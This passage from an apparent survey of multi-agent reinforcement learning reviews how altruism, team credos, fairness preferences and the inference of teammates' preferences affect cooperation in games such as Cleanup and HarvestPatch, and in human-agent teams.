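McKee and colleagues tested target angles in two games. In HarvestPatch, as in Commons Harvest, a patch of apples that is picked bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if agents keep a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the orchard, so each agent would prefer the others to do it.

Each population had 30 agents, and random groups of five played together for 1,000 steps at a time. In uniform populations, all agents shared a single target, which was 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the researchers drew the targets from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The mixed populations were only moderately diverse, and with a mean of 75°, most agents were still much more altruistic than selfish.

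The table gives average collective rewards and equality scores. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Targets | HarvestPatch: reward | Equality | Cleanup: reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
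| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much reward as the uniform altruists and divided it far more equally. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the most reward, but a few agents got most of it.

The gain in Cleanup may come from having agents that are very but not completely altruistic, rather than from diversity. There was no uniform population at 75° to rule this out. The two kinds of population have the same mean angle only at 45°, where mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and uniform ones earned 666. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation of 236 between mixed populations. In Cleanup, both kinds earned almost nothing at 45°.

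There is some evidence that diversity itself helps. In HarvestPatch, among mixed populations with a high mean target, those with more varied targets had a slightly higher median reward. McKee and colleagues found no significant such effect in Cleanup. They chose w to suit uniform altruists, so the tuning did not favour the mixed populations.

### The range of skills that agents learned

When every agent prefers to give reward away, the team has a coordination problem because some agent has to receive it. In the populations where all agents were equally altruistic, most learned to support the others, while a few learned to collect the apples. McKee and colleagues regard this as a form of the lazy agent problem. The agents kept their roles whatever group they were in.

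Fixed roles are risky when groups change. In a hypothetical population where 24 of the 30 agents only clean and six only pick, about 30% of random groups of five would have no picker, so nobody would collect the apples that the cleaners make possible.

McKee and colleagues used the median reward as a sign that agents had learned to do more than one job. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. This comparison has the same weakness as the one above, because it sets all the mixed populations against all the uniform ones, and two thirds of the uniform ones were at the extremes of 0° and 90°.

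The researchers then examined one successful mixed population in each game, both with a mean target of 75°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch alone and kept farther from other agents, which spread the picking over more patches. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and were more likely to go to the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting until the orchard was empty.

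A mixed population can also be used to train another agent. Madhushani and colleagues first trained agents with different target angles, then froze them and trained a selfish newcomer against them. In games like Stag Hunt, where both players gain most by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing, the newcomer learned to adjust to its partner and then did better with partners it had never met. The same happened in games like Chicken, where two players who both take the risky option get the worst outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the newcomer learned to treat every partner the same way and did poorly with new ones. This may be because defecting earns a higher reward against any partner that does not respond to it, so the newcomer had no reason to tell its partners apart.

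### Credo

An agent may care more about a few close colleagues than about everyone else. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, study populations divided into teams. An agent's *credo* (ψ, φ, ω) lists the weights it gives to its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. The weights add up to 1, and the agent maximises

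ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × population average.

Suppose six agents form three teams of two, and one agent picks an apple worth 1. With a credo of (0, 0, 1), the apple is worth 1/6 to the picker. With (0.2, 0, 0.8) it is worth 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 1/3, and with (0.2, 0.8, 0) it is worth 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. So even a small weight on its own reward can double an agent's reward for picking an apple.

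To see how a credo changes the incentive to cooperate, Radke and colleagues analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. The partner is a teammate with probability ν. Cooperating has three effects:

- It lowers the agent's own reward by c.
- It raises the average reward of the pair by (b − c)/2, which the analysis uses as the population's reward.
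- It changes the team's reward by (b − c)/2 if the partner is a teammate and by −c if not. The expected change is ν(b + c)/2 − c.

The agent therefore gains by cooperating when

ω(b − c)/2 + φ[ν(b + c)/2 − c] ≥ ψc.

With b = 5, c = 1 and ν = 0.5, the condition for cooperating becomes 2ω + 0.5φ ≥ ψ. An agent with a credo of (0.2, 0.8, 0) cooperates because 0.4 is more than 0.2, and one with (0.4, 0.6, 0) defects because 0.3 is less than 0.4. If only one partner in five is a teammate, the coefficient of φ falls to −0.4, so even an agent that cares only about its team should defect.

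This version follows the derivation in the paper's appendix up to the last few steps. The published formula divides only the team's term by (b + c)/2, so with b = 5 and c = 1 the team's reward gets a third of the weight it should. In the example with ν = 0.5 and no weight on the population, the published formula gives 1/7 instead of 1/3 as the highest self-weight at which cooperation is worthwhile.

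Radke and colleagues then trained 25 agents in five teams of five. They tried all 21 credos with weights in steps of 0.2, three costs of cooperating (1, 2 and 3, with a benefit of 5) and three probabilities of meeting a teammate. Agents that cared only about their team learned to cooperate in five of the nine conditions, although they had an incentive to defect in eight, so the one-round formula is a poor guide to what learning agents do. In one of the five conditions, almost all of them also cooperated with members of other teams, whose rewards they did not share. Radke and colleagues suspect that rewards varied less within teams and that successful cooperation with teammates gave the agents a strong signal to cooperate.

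### When partly selfish agents did better

Agents that cared only about the population did as well as possible in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best outcome only requires everyone to cooperate. Cleanup is harder because the agents also have to divide the work. Radke and colleagues trained six agents in three teams of two, again with 21 credos, and ran each experiment eight times.

| Credo (self, team, population) | Average reward per agent | Typical division of work |
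|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 230 | Four clean, two pick over 700 apples each |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 306 | Two clean, four pick about 600 each |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 299 | Two clean, four pick about 600 each |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 250 | Fewer than two clean full-time, and the four main pickers get just over 400 each |

The second credo earned 33% more than the first, and the third earned 30% more. The other credos among the five best were (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), all of which put most of the weight on the team. Entirely selfish agents earned the least.

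The divisions of work come from single runs that Radke and colleagues considered typical. Four pickers with 600 apples each would bring the average to 400, well above the reported averages of 306 and 299, so the agents must have done much worse in some other runs. A designer who uses one of these credos should expect results to vary from run to run.

When the agents shared all rewards equally, the cleaners had too little reason to try anything else. Each cleaner received a sixth of the reward for every apple, which was enough to keep it cleaning, and the four cleaners never discovered that two would be enough. Two more agents learned to pick apples when agents gave some weight to their own reward, but agents stopped cleaning when that weight was too high.

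The six fully aligned agents had no conflict of interest, since all of them would have earned more with four pickers. They failed to learn this arrangement, and Radke and colleagues suspect that sharing every reward among all six made credit assignment too hard. Radke and colleagues see a parallel with the work of Durugkar and colleagues, whose agents also did best when they gave some weight to their own preferences.

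Earlier experiments support this explanation. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) had teammates share everything and varied only the number and size of the teams. In Cleanup, two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six, and in both cases the six agents tended to settle into two cleaners and four pickers. *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (Radke, 2023) used a simpler game, in which an agent must visit one place before anyone can collect a reward at another. Teams of two coordinated well, but agents in large teams struggled and learned less about which of their actions were valuable.

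All agents in these credo experiments had the same weights, so the gains do not come from differences between members. Radke's thesis also describes populations in which credos differ between teams, such as one team of selfish agents, three whose members care about their own team and one whose members care about everybody, but the members of each team still share one credo.

### Combining altruism with fairness

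An altruistic agent may accept a very unequal division if the others gain enough. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore add a preference for equality. For two agents, each maximises

[(1 − λ) × ownᵖ + λ × otherᵖ]^(1/p),

where λ is the weight on the other agent and p, which is at most 1, controls fairness. (The paper writes 1 − λ as α and p as ρ.) At p = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As p falls, an unequal division becomes worth less. With λ = 0.7, three ways of dividing ten apples have these values:

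| Own apples, other's apples | p = 1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10, 0 | 3 | 0.02 |

The preference for fairness makes the agent favor an equal split, when it would otherwise rather let its teammate have everything. Since two agents rarely pick apples at the same moment, the formula uses their discounted future rewards instead of the rewards in a single step.

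Wei and colleagues tested this in Cleanup with two agents and made the game harder by having half of all cleaning attempts fail. They compared agents that had λ = 0.7 and p = 0.2 with three other kinds. One kind was selfish and another maximised the pair's average reward. The third was *inequity-averse*, meaning that its members lost reward whenever one earned more or less than the other. The averages over ten runs were:

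| Agents | Joint reward per step | Cleaning actions per step | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic and fair | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Shared reward | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The agents with a shared reward cleaned almost as much as the altruistic and fair agents but earned 42% less, and one of the two agents sharing a reward did all the cleaning. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine out of ten runs when they were altruistic and fair, in two when they were inequity-averse, and in none when they were selfish or shared their reward.

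This comparison does not separate the effects of altruism and fairness. Shared reward is the same as λ = 0.5 with p = 1, so the winning agents were more altruistic as well as fairer, and they also looked further ahead. Wei and colleagues separate the effects better by changing one setting at a time. As they raised λ, the agents cleaned more, but at the highest level of altruism both rewards and work became very unequal. As they lowered p with λ fixed at 0.7, total cleaning barely changed, but the agents shared both the work and the reward more equally. Adding fairness to altruism therefore mainly helped the agents divide the burden more equally. The paper does not report how much more the combination earns than altruism alone at its best setting.

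They also tested Harvest, in which agents can pick apples faster than they grow back. The altruistic and fair agents earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for shared reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. All of these figures come from one random seed. Most of the gain came from altruism, since the agents' rewards were already nearly equal without a preference for fairness.

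Researchers disagree about whether specialisation is a problem. McKee and colleagues treat it as a failure to learn general skills, while Radke and colleagues treat it as a useful division into roles. The results fit both views. Two full-time cleaners were enough for six agents in one version of Cleanup, but a single cleaner did badly in Wei and colleagues' harder version. A designer should find out how many agents each job needs before rewarding them for sharing it equally.

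### Teams with a separate joint goal

These experiments mostly study social dilemmas, where the collective result is the sum of what the agents earn for themselves. A finished house, by contrast, is worth something to the crew beyond their individual preferences. In the carpenter's reward, αRₑ + (1 − α)[(1 − λ)Rₖ + λRⱼ], the experiments vary λ but have no shared reward Rₑ.

In these games, more concern for others improved the collective result because that result included the others' rewards. The same reasoning applies to teams like the firebosses, but not to a crew whose members care about floor plans.

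The findings about learning apply more widely, because agents that share every reward have a common goal in any game. They can still get stuck in a poor division of work, and some individual reward can help them out of it, as it did in the predator and chord tasks, which have a joint goal. But giving weight to an agent's dislike of carrying bricks may not help it learn, because avoiding bricks adds nothing to the total, whereas an agent that wants apples adds to it by picking them.

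A designer can add a joint goal to a credo, because Radke and colleagues allow almost any function as the team's reward. Suppose φ is the weight on the reward for the house, ψ is the weight on the carpenter's own preferences, and ω is the weight on the average of the carpenter's and the mason's. With the three options from the first example of the carpenter's week, the credo decides as follows:

| Carpenter's choice | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
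|---|---|---|
| Keep to the quickest schedule | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Build the kitchen the carpenter likes | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Build the kitchen the mason likes | 4.5 | 4.7 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from the carpenter's own preferences to the house is enough to keep construction on schedule. None of these studies tested such a credo, so its effect on learning is unknown.

### When the altruistic members bear the cost

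In McKee and colleagues' mixed population, the agents with the highest targets did the most cleaning, which earns no reward. A designer who gives members different degrees of concern therefore also decides, perhaps unintentionally, who does the unrewarded work. The same can happen with different mixing factors, since an agent with α = 0.98 nearly ignores its own preferences. This division of work resembles free riding in SPIRE, where less responsible agents earned more because their teammates were reliable.

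Common measures can hide this. Suppose six agents form three teams of two. Two agents from different teams do all the cleaning, equally, and the other four pick 600 apples each. With the equality formula that Wei and colleagues use, the same situation produces these numbers:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average reward | 400 |
| Median reward before sharing | 600 |
| Equality of rewards if the whole population shares | 1 |
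| Equality of rewards if teammates share | 0.8 |
| Equality of rewards before sharing | 0.6 |
| Equality of cleaning | 0.2 |
| Lowest reward before sharing | 0 |

The median shows when a few agents take nearly everything, as in the uniform altruistic populations, but not when a burden falls on fewer than half of the members. Equality after sharing doesn't show who does the work either. Radke and colleagues measure equality this way, so their fully aligned population is perfectly equal by definition, even though four agents clean and two pick. Sharing compensates the cleaners only if the reward is transferable, like money.

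How equal rewards are after sharing can also depend on how the agents are divided into teams. Radke and colleagues found that with three teams of two, one team left the cleaning to the other two and earned more per member. In the example, each member of that team gets 600 and everyone else gets 300. Rewards were more equal with two teams of three.

Measuring how equally the agents share the cleaning shows whether the burden is uneven, but not who bears it. To find that out, the designer has to compare the work and individual rewards of members with different degrees of concern for others, as McKee and colleagues did for cleaning. The comparison should use each agent's preference score, not the reward it learns from. An altruistic agent with λ = 1 can have a high training reward while none of its own preferences are met, because its training reward counts only what its teammates get.

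An uneven division may be harmless and even efficient if an agent has no stake beyond the target angle its designer gave it. But if the agent represents a person, such as one of four friends planning a trip, that person loses out because of a setting they may not know about. The designer can then rotate the high target angles among the agents from one job to the next, or guarantee every member a minimum that its concern for others cannot override.

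## Working with teammates whose preferences are unknown

An agent can care a great deal about its teammates and still treat them badly if it does not know what they want. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the carpenter built the mason's favourite kitchen because it knew the mason's rewards. Suppose the carpenter wrongly believes that the mason shares its taste, and so expects its own favourite kitchen to give the mason a reward of 8 and the other kitchen −4. It then values its own favourite at 6.5 and builds it. The mason gets −4, the same reward as with a selfish carpenter.

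Weighted sums need the most knowledge of teammates' preferences, and the simple social code needs less. Partial cooperation needs the least, since each agent checks only its own costs, but it works only if all the agents follow the same algorithm.

Research on *ad hoc teamwork* studies agents that join teammates they have never trained with, without an agreed plan or way to communicate. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) points out that most of this research gives everyone the same reward, so the teammates differ only in how they pursue it. If they also have private preferences, an agent joining the team has to find out what they want as well as how they work. The STAR agents could learn from a human teammate's feedback, but often an agent can only watch its teammates.

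### Inferring preferences and altruism from behaviour

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover two things from an agent's behaviour: its *intrinsic reward*, which is what it wants for itself, and its altruism level κ (λ in the paper). They assume that each agent maximises

own intrinsic reward + κ × average intrinsic reward of its teammates.

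At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it cares as much about its teammates' average as about itself. At κ = −1 it values their losses as much as its own gains. In a team of two, κ = 1 leads to the same choices as λ = 0.5.

An observer sees only actions, which depend on the whole sum. Suppose the carpenter carries bricks for the mason, who gains 4 from this. Two very different carpenters would do so:

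| | Altruist who dislikes carrying | Egoist who likes carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward for carrying | −3 | +1 |
| Altruism level κ | 1 | 0 |
| Value of carrying for the mason, who gains 4 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 1 |
| Value of carrying for the electrician, who gains 1 | −3 + 1 = −2 | 1 |

Watching the carpenter work with the mason for longer does not show whether it is an egoist. Even if agents sometimes make mistakes, and make them less often when they would lose more, both possible carpenters make the same mistakes equally often because carrying is worth 1 to each. But a teammate who wrongly takes the carpenter for an egoist will give it bricks every day, and the carpenter loses 3 each day. A day with the electrician distinguishes the two, since only the egoist still tends to carry.

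Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. If an observer sees only one team, the agents' intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous even when the observer knows all the altruism levels. For example, if there is no discounting, a carpenter that gains 5 extra points when a staircase reaches the half-built stage and loses 5 when it leaves that stage behaves the same as one without those points, so the observer can't tell whether they exist. If the observer sees each agent in two teams, and the agent's teammates behave differently enough between the two, it can determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. Three different teams may be enough for this if there is one more agent than a team needs.

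The proof relies on strong assumptions. The agents must know each other's intrinsic rewards, so the method helps an outsider who studies a familiar team more than it helps a team of strangers. Each agent must also have the same altruism level towards everyone. Without this assumption, the table's first column would also fit a third carpenter, whose own reward is −1 and whose altruism level is 0.5 towards the mason and −1 towards the electrician. For this carpenter too, carrying is worth 1 with the mason and −2 with the electrician. People often favour some colleagues over others, which is why Eisen et al. gave agents a separate tolerance for each neighbour.

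Two methods of estimating the rewards were tested. One calculates the equilibrium that each candidate set of rewards would produce and compares it with the observed actions. The other estimates the agents' policies from their actions, then looks for rewards under which each policy is close to a good response to the others. The second method needs less computation because it avoids calculating equilibria.

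The first experiments used random games with three players, 512 states and a pool of four agents. Random guessing would produce an error of 1. The policy-based method had an error of 0.024 for altruism with observations from four teams, compared with 0.352 when all the observations came from one team. The equilibrium-based method did surprisingly well with a single team (0.059, compared with 0.040 with four), perhaps because the simulated agents behaved exactly as it assumes. It was less robust in games with four players. Two existing methods that learned from one team had errors of 0.855 and 3.313, the second worse than random guessing.

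The second test measures how such errors affect a teammate. Three simulated chefs work in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, two per shift. One likes delivering food, one likes cooking, and one likes both. All are selfish or slightly hostile, with κ between −0.25 and 0. An AI partner observes them and infers their rewards. It then replaces one chef and uses the inferred rewards to act towards the other with a chosen level of altruism. The error is how far the remaining chef's results differed from those it would have had if the partner had known the true rewards. It was 0.025 when the partner had learned from all three pairs of chefs, and 0.330 when it had learned from only one.

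A partner using one of the existing methods had an error of 0.450. When the designers raised that partner's altruism level, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the partner worked hard for things the chef did not want. Increasing an agent's concern for others is therefore risky until it has a good model of their preferences.

### Training with many possible partners

A designer can also prepare an agent for unfamiliar teammates by varying its training partners. In 2023, Yu and co-authors trained an agent for a cooking game with partners that had hidden preferences over events in the kitchen. One partner might like fetching ingredients and avoid serving, while another does the opposite. An agent that always expects its partner to serve will fail with the first, so the agent in training has to learn to watch its partner and do the tasks its partner neglects.

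This approach does not require the agent to name its partner's preferences, but the agent has to train with partners whose preferences cover those it will meet later. Even with five events, each of which a partner may like, dislike or ignore, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

A partner's preferences may also leave no reason to work together at all. Taylor-Davies and colleagues study agents whose goals overlap fully, partly or not at all. Some goals need two agents and others can be reached alone. A goal is worth pursuing if the agent wants it and can achieve it, which means that

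worthwhile goals = own goals ∩ (teammates' goals ∪ goals achievable alone).

In the first task, two agents move on a grid. Each corner is worth 1 to some agents and 0 to others, and an agent earns the reward only if its partner goes to the same corner. The square in the centre is worth 0.2 and needs no partner. An agent that reaches any of these squares has to stay there. It should therefore choose a corner it values when it believes the probability that its partner will join it there is above 0.2. In the second task, agents collect apples, oranges and plums, and some fruits are too heavy for one agent.

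Each agent can see a noisy signal of its partner's goals. The researchers' method, GRILL, learns in two stages:

1. The agent imitates recorded behaviour of other agents. It sorts the recordings by the goal that each seems to pursue, without being told the goals, and learns how to reach each one.
2. It learns by reinforcement which goal to choose in each situation.

The first stage is useful with any partner, because a partner's preferences affect only the agent's choice of goal, not how it reaches an apple.

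The comparison included a standard reinforcement learner (proximal policy optimization) and two methods, LIAM and OMG, that build a model of the teammate. In the grid task, all of them did about as well as a scripted agent with full information when goals overlapped. When no goals overlapped, all did considerably worse, and the standard learner chose the centre less than 30% of the time. In the fruit task, GRILL earned clearly more than the others in every condition and pursued worthwhile goals over 90% of the time, but when goals overlapped, it missed chances to cooperate slightly more often than the other methods.

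Unlike the other learners, GRILL also had recordings of competent agents to imitate, which may partly explain its advantage. The comparisons with pretrained predators had the same problem. The experiments used only one teammate at a time.

A second version of GRILL learned to predict the teammate's actions. In the fruit task, this raised the average reward by 5.5% when the signal of the partner's goals was fairly clear, by 95.2% when it was very noisy, and by 142.6% when there was no signal. So learning to predict a partner's actions helps a lot when an agent has little other information about the partner's goals, and very little when those goals are already clear.

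### Judging teammates by one's own rewards

People often guess how others feel by imagining themselves in the same position. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) gives learning agents a similar ability. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then uses the same method to estimate its teammates' rewards from theirs. For example, if a carpenter has learned that a day of carrying bricks lowers its reward by 4 points, it assumes that the day lowers the mason's reward by 4 points too.

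The agent can use these estimates to add a social term to its reward, as earlier methods did with the teammates' true rewards. Alternatively, it can leave its reward unchanged and use the estimates to reinforce the actions after which its teammates did better than it expected. The researchers also tested a *look-ahead*, which credits teammates with what they are likely to earn next. For example, a teammate that has just cleaned the river in Cleanup has earned nothing yet, but the look-ahead credits it with the apples it is likely to collect soon.

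The results for Cleanup with five agents, averaged over eight training runs, were:

| Agents | Total reward | Poorest agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No concern for others | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates used in the update | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

Agents therefore learned to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards, and the last group also shared the cleaning and the apples about equally. The inequity-averse agents that used estimates earned more than those that saw the true rewards because they also had look-ahead, which the true-reward agents in the table lacked. Look-ahead roughly doubled the total reward of agents that used estimates, so without it they would have earned less than the true-reward agents.

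In Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever, at a penalty of 1 each, so that the other two can leave and receive 10 each. Selfish agents got a total reward near 0. The best agents with estimates of their teammates' rewards reached the maximum total of 20 − 3 = 17, as did agents given the true rewards, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. When the agents also kept a record of who had received the most in earlier rounds, they took turns more often. The total fell to 13.1, but even the agent with the lowest reward then had a net gain, averaging 1.3.

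Estimates worked less well in Commons Harvest. Agents in this version can fire a beam that reduces the target's reward by 50, and this large penalty dominated what they learned about rewards. Benevolent agents earned a total of 416 with estimated rewards and 657 with true rewards, while agents with no concern for others earned 211. But one agent received about 560 of the 657, so using true rewards did not help most of the group.

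The look-ahead also became harmful when agents could see only the area around them. Inequity-averse agents reacted to nonexistent differences in prospects, and cooperation collapsed. Benevolent agents that used the estimates only in the update continued to cooperate. This version is the better choice when a designer does not know how much the agents will see.

All these agents valued the same events, which makes it easiest for an agent to judge others by itself. In another test, two of the five Cleanup agents valued apples twice as much as the others did. Using the estimates still led to a more equal division than using true rewards, but no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

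Opposite tastes would be a greater problem for self-reference. In Multiagent Tetris, move B gives agent 1 four points and takes three from agent 2. If agent 1 assumed that agent 2 shared its preferences, it would conclude that agent 2 also gains four, and would make the move as a favour. Self-reference is therefore suitable for burdens that everyone dislikes, such as carrying bricks, but not for choices on which tastes may conflict, such as floor plans. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its own rewards as a first estimate of its teammates' rewards and correct that estimate as it watches them, which would combine self-reference with inference.

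### When teammates disagree about what is fair

Agents that know each other's preferences and want to cooperate can still fail because they have different ideas of a fair outcome. Suppose the carpenter and the mason must build to the same plan. If they do not, both get 0. The open plan is worth 4 to the carpenter and 1 to the mason, and the walled plan is worth 2 to each. Three common rules recommend three different outcomes:

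- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum, so it chooses the open plan (4 + 1 = 5).
- The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller reward, so it chooses the walled plan (2 each).
- The *Nash bargaining rule* maximises the product of what the two gain compared with no agreement. It recommends using each plan half of the time, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and a product of 4.5. Either plan alone has a product of 4.

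*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) argues that this problem is easy to miss because most experiments use games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The problem is also mild in symmetric games. If each builder gets the same bonus of 2 for its own favourite plan, they can toss a coin, which satisfies every rule that treats them alike. In an asymmetric game, these rules can exclude some outcomes but may not all select the same one. For example, none of them ranks rewards of 1 and 11 above rewards of 15 and 10, although the second player would prefer 1 and 11.

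The danger is greatest when different companies or people train their agents separately. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues from March 2021, tests this with the same rewards as in the example, in a game that lasts 100 rounds. The agents use a form of tit-for-tat. Each learns a cooperative policy that follows its fairness rule and a punishment policy, and switches to punishment when the other player defects. The average rewards per round were:

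| Fairness rules | Training | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the sum | Together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the sum | Separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality | Separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | Separately | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two agents with different fairness rules got nothing, although either would have cooperated well with a copy of itself. Each kept choosing its own plan for the whole game. LOLA, an algorithm in which each agent considers how its own learning will change the other's, has no explicit fairness rule, but separate training runs still settled on different outcomes. Pairs that had trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, while pairs from separate runs earned 1.30 and 0.70. In the prisoner's dilemma, the separately trained LOLA agents all cooperated.

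An agent can also mistake a teammate's different preferences for defection. Stastny and colleagues designed a grid game in which two players earn the highest total by always collecting coins together, but doing so benefits one player more than the other. A player that cares about equality therefore sometimes collects a coin alone to make up the difference. Its partner, which maximises the total, treated some of these moves as defection and punished them.

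### The cost of being flexible

One proposed remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which has a list of fairness rules it is willing to follow. When its partner's behaviour does not fit its current rule, the agent checks whether another rule on the list would explain it. If so, it picks a rule from the list again. It punishes its partner only for behaviour that no rule on the list explains. In the plan-choosing game, such agents came close to the best possible results, and coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common.

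But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If the carpenter accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule and the mason accepts only the egalitarian one, they will always end up with the walled plan. The 2021 draft describes a version in which agents announce their lists before they start. They choose at random among the rules on both lists, and if there are none, they fall back on a default that gives them 1 and 0.3. With the ideal rewards for each plan, the first number for the carpenter and the second for the mason, the choice looks like this:

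| | Mason accepts both rules | Mason insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter accepts both rules | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Carpenter insists on the highest sum | 4, 1 | 1, 0.3 |

If both agents are flexible, either can gain by insisting on its favourite rule, so mutual flexibility is not a Nash equilibrium. In both equilibria in the table, one agent insists and the other is flexible. Suppose the carpenter thinks the mason will insist with probability q. It then expects 4 − 3q from insisting and 3 − q from being flexible, so it should insist if q is below one half. If each agent thinks the other is more likely to be flexible, both insist and get the worst result in the table.

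Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental, since an agent that adapts to its partner's idea of fairness gives the partner a reason not to adapt. Designers can avoid it by agreeing on a rule before they train their agents. Within one team, this is usually possible and much easier than having the agents work out a rule themselves. It may not be possible across companies, because the designers may also disagree about what is fair.

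These experiments assume that the agents know each other's rewards. The 2025 inference methods could relax this assumption by estimating what an agent wants and how altruistic it is, but they don't estimate which division it considers fair.

### What people judged fair

When people work in the team, the designer can ask them about fairness. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) had people decorate virtual cookies in a team of two while a simulated robot assigned the work. Cookies with whole letters were easier to make than cookies with letters built from squares. The researchers measured how fast each participant made both kinds and asked how much they liked various themes, such as their local football team and its rival. Participants believed their teammate was a person, but it was a program whose abilities and preferences the researchers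 had chosen.

In the first study, six participants worked with a robot that only maximised output and with one that tried to equalise how much each member's abilities and preferences were used. According to the researchers' formula, the second robot should have scored 7 out of 7 for fairness, but participants gave it 3.33, compared with 2.67 for the first. Their teams also made 22% fewer cookies with the second robot. The most able participants disliked having fewer chances to do what they were best at.

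The researchers therefore turned to *equity*, the idea that members who contribute more to a team should get more from it. Their formula has the robot compare each member's ratio of outcomes to inputs. The outcomes are the number of tasks of each type, weighted by how much the member likes them, and the inputs are the member's abilities. If the carpenter's abilities add up to 1.2 and the mason's to 0.8, outcomes of 6 for the carpenter and 4 for the mason are equitable, because both ratios are 5. The formula counts ability rather than work done, so a skilled member gets a larger share even in a week when their work is easy.

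The new robot gave a weight of 0.7 to efficiency and 0.3 to equity. In the second study, seven participants were better at the work than their teammate but preferred the tasks they were slower at:

| | Efficient robot | Equity robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies made by the team | 16.30 | 14.45 |
| Participant's rounds on the preferred task, out of 8 | 0 | 3.57 |
| Fairness regarding preferences, out of 7 | 3.71 | 5.14 |
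| Fairness overall, out of 7 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Participants noticed that the equity robot took their preferences into account, but rated it barely fairer overall. When the researchers asked four of them which robot they would choose next time, two picked the efficient robot and two the equity robot. This does not support the paper's suggestion that people will prefer a robot that balances efficiency with equity. It fits earlier findings, which Chang and colleagues cite, that people want robots to respect their preferences only if this does not slow the team down too much.

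The studies are too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers did no statistical tests. The efficient robot also came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. In the second study, participants knew from the instructions which robot considered preferences, which may have raised its rating on that question. All seven participants were the more able member of their team. A designer who asks only such members what is fair may get a rule that favours them, and we do not know whether less able members would accept a rule that rewards ability.

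### When to ask, and what a false answer gains

Asking is usually better than inferring when the team has little time to observe or a mistake is hard to undo. Finding out from behaviour whether the carpenter likes carrying bricks would take a second team, but asking takes only one question if the carpenter answers honestly. Asking also works for situations that have not happened yet, such as choosing between two floor plans for an unbuilt house. GRILL's results support this, because predicting a partner's actions added little when the partner's goals were already fairly clear.

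Inferring members' preferences is more useful than asking about them when members cannot describe their preferences or would gain by lying. Chang and colleagues sensibly combine the two approaches by asking members about their preferences but measuring their abilities.

The lie that benefits a member depends on how the team uses the answers. A member gains by exaggerating if the team adds up its members' rewards, but under the equity formula it gains by claiming to enjoy its work less than it does. In the example above, a carpenter that halves all its ratings appears to have outcomes of 3 and a ratio of 2.5, half of the mason's. To restore equity, the robot would give the carpenter more of the tasks it likes, which would leave the mason worse off. Putting every member's ratings on the same scale limits this, but a member can still lie about which tasks it likes.

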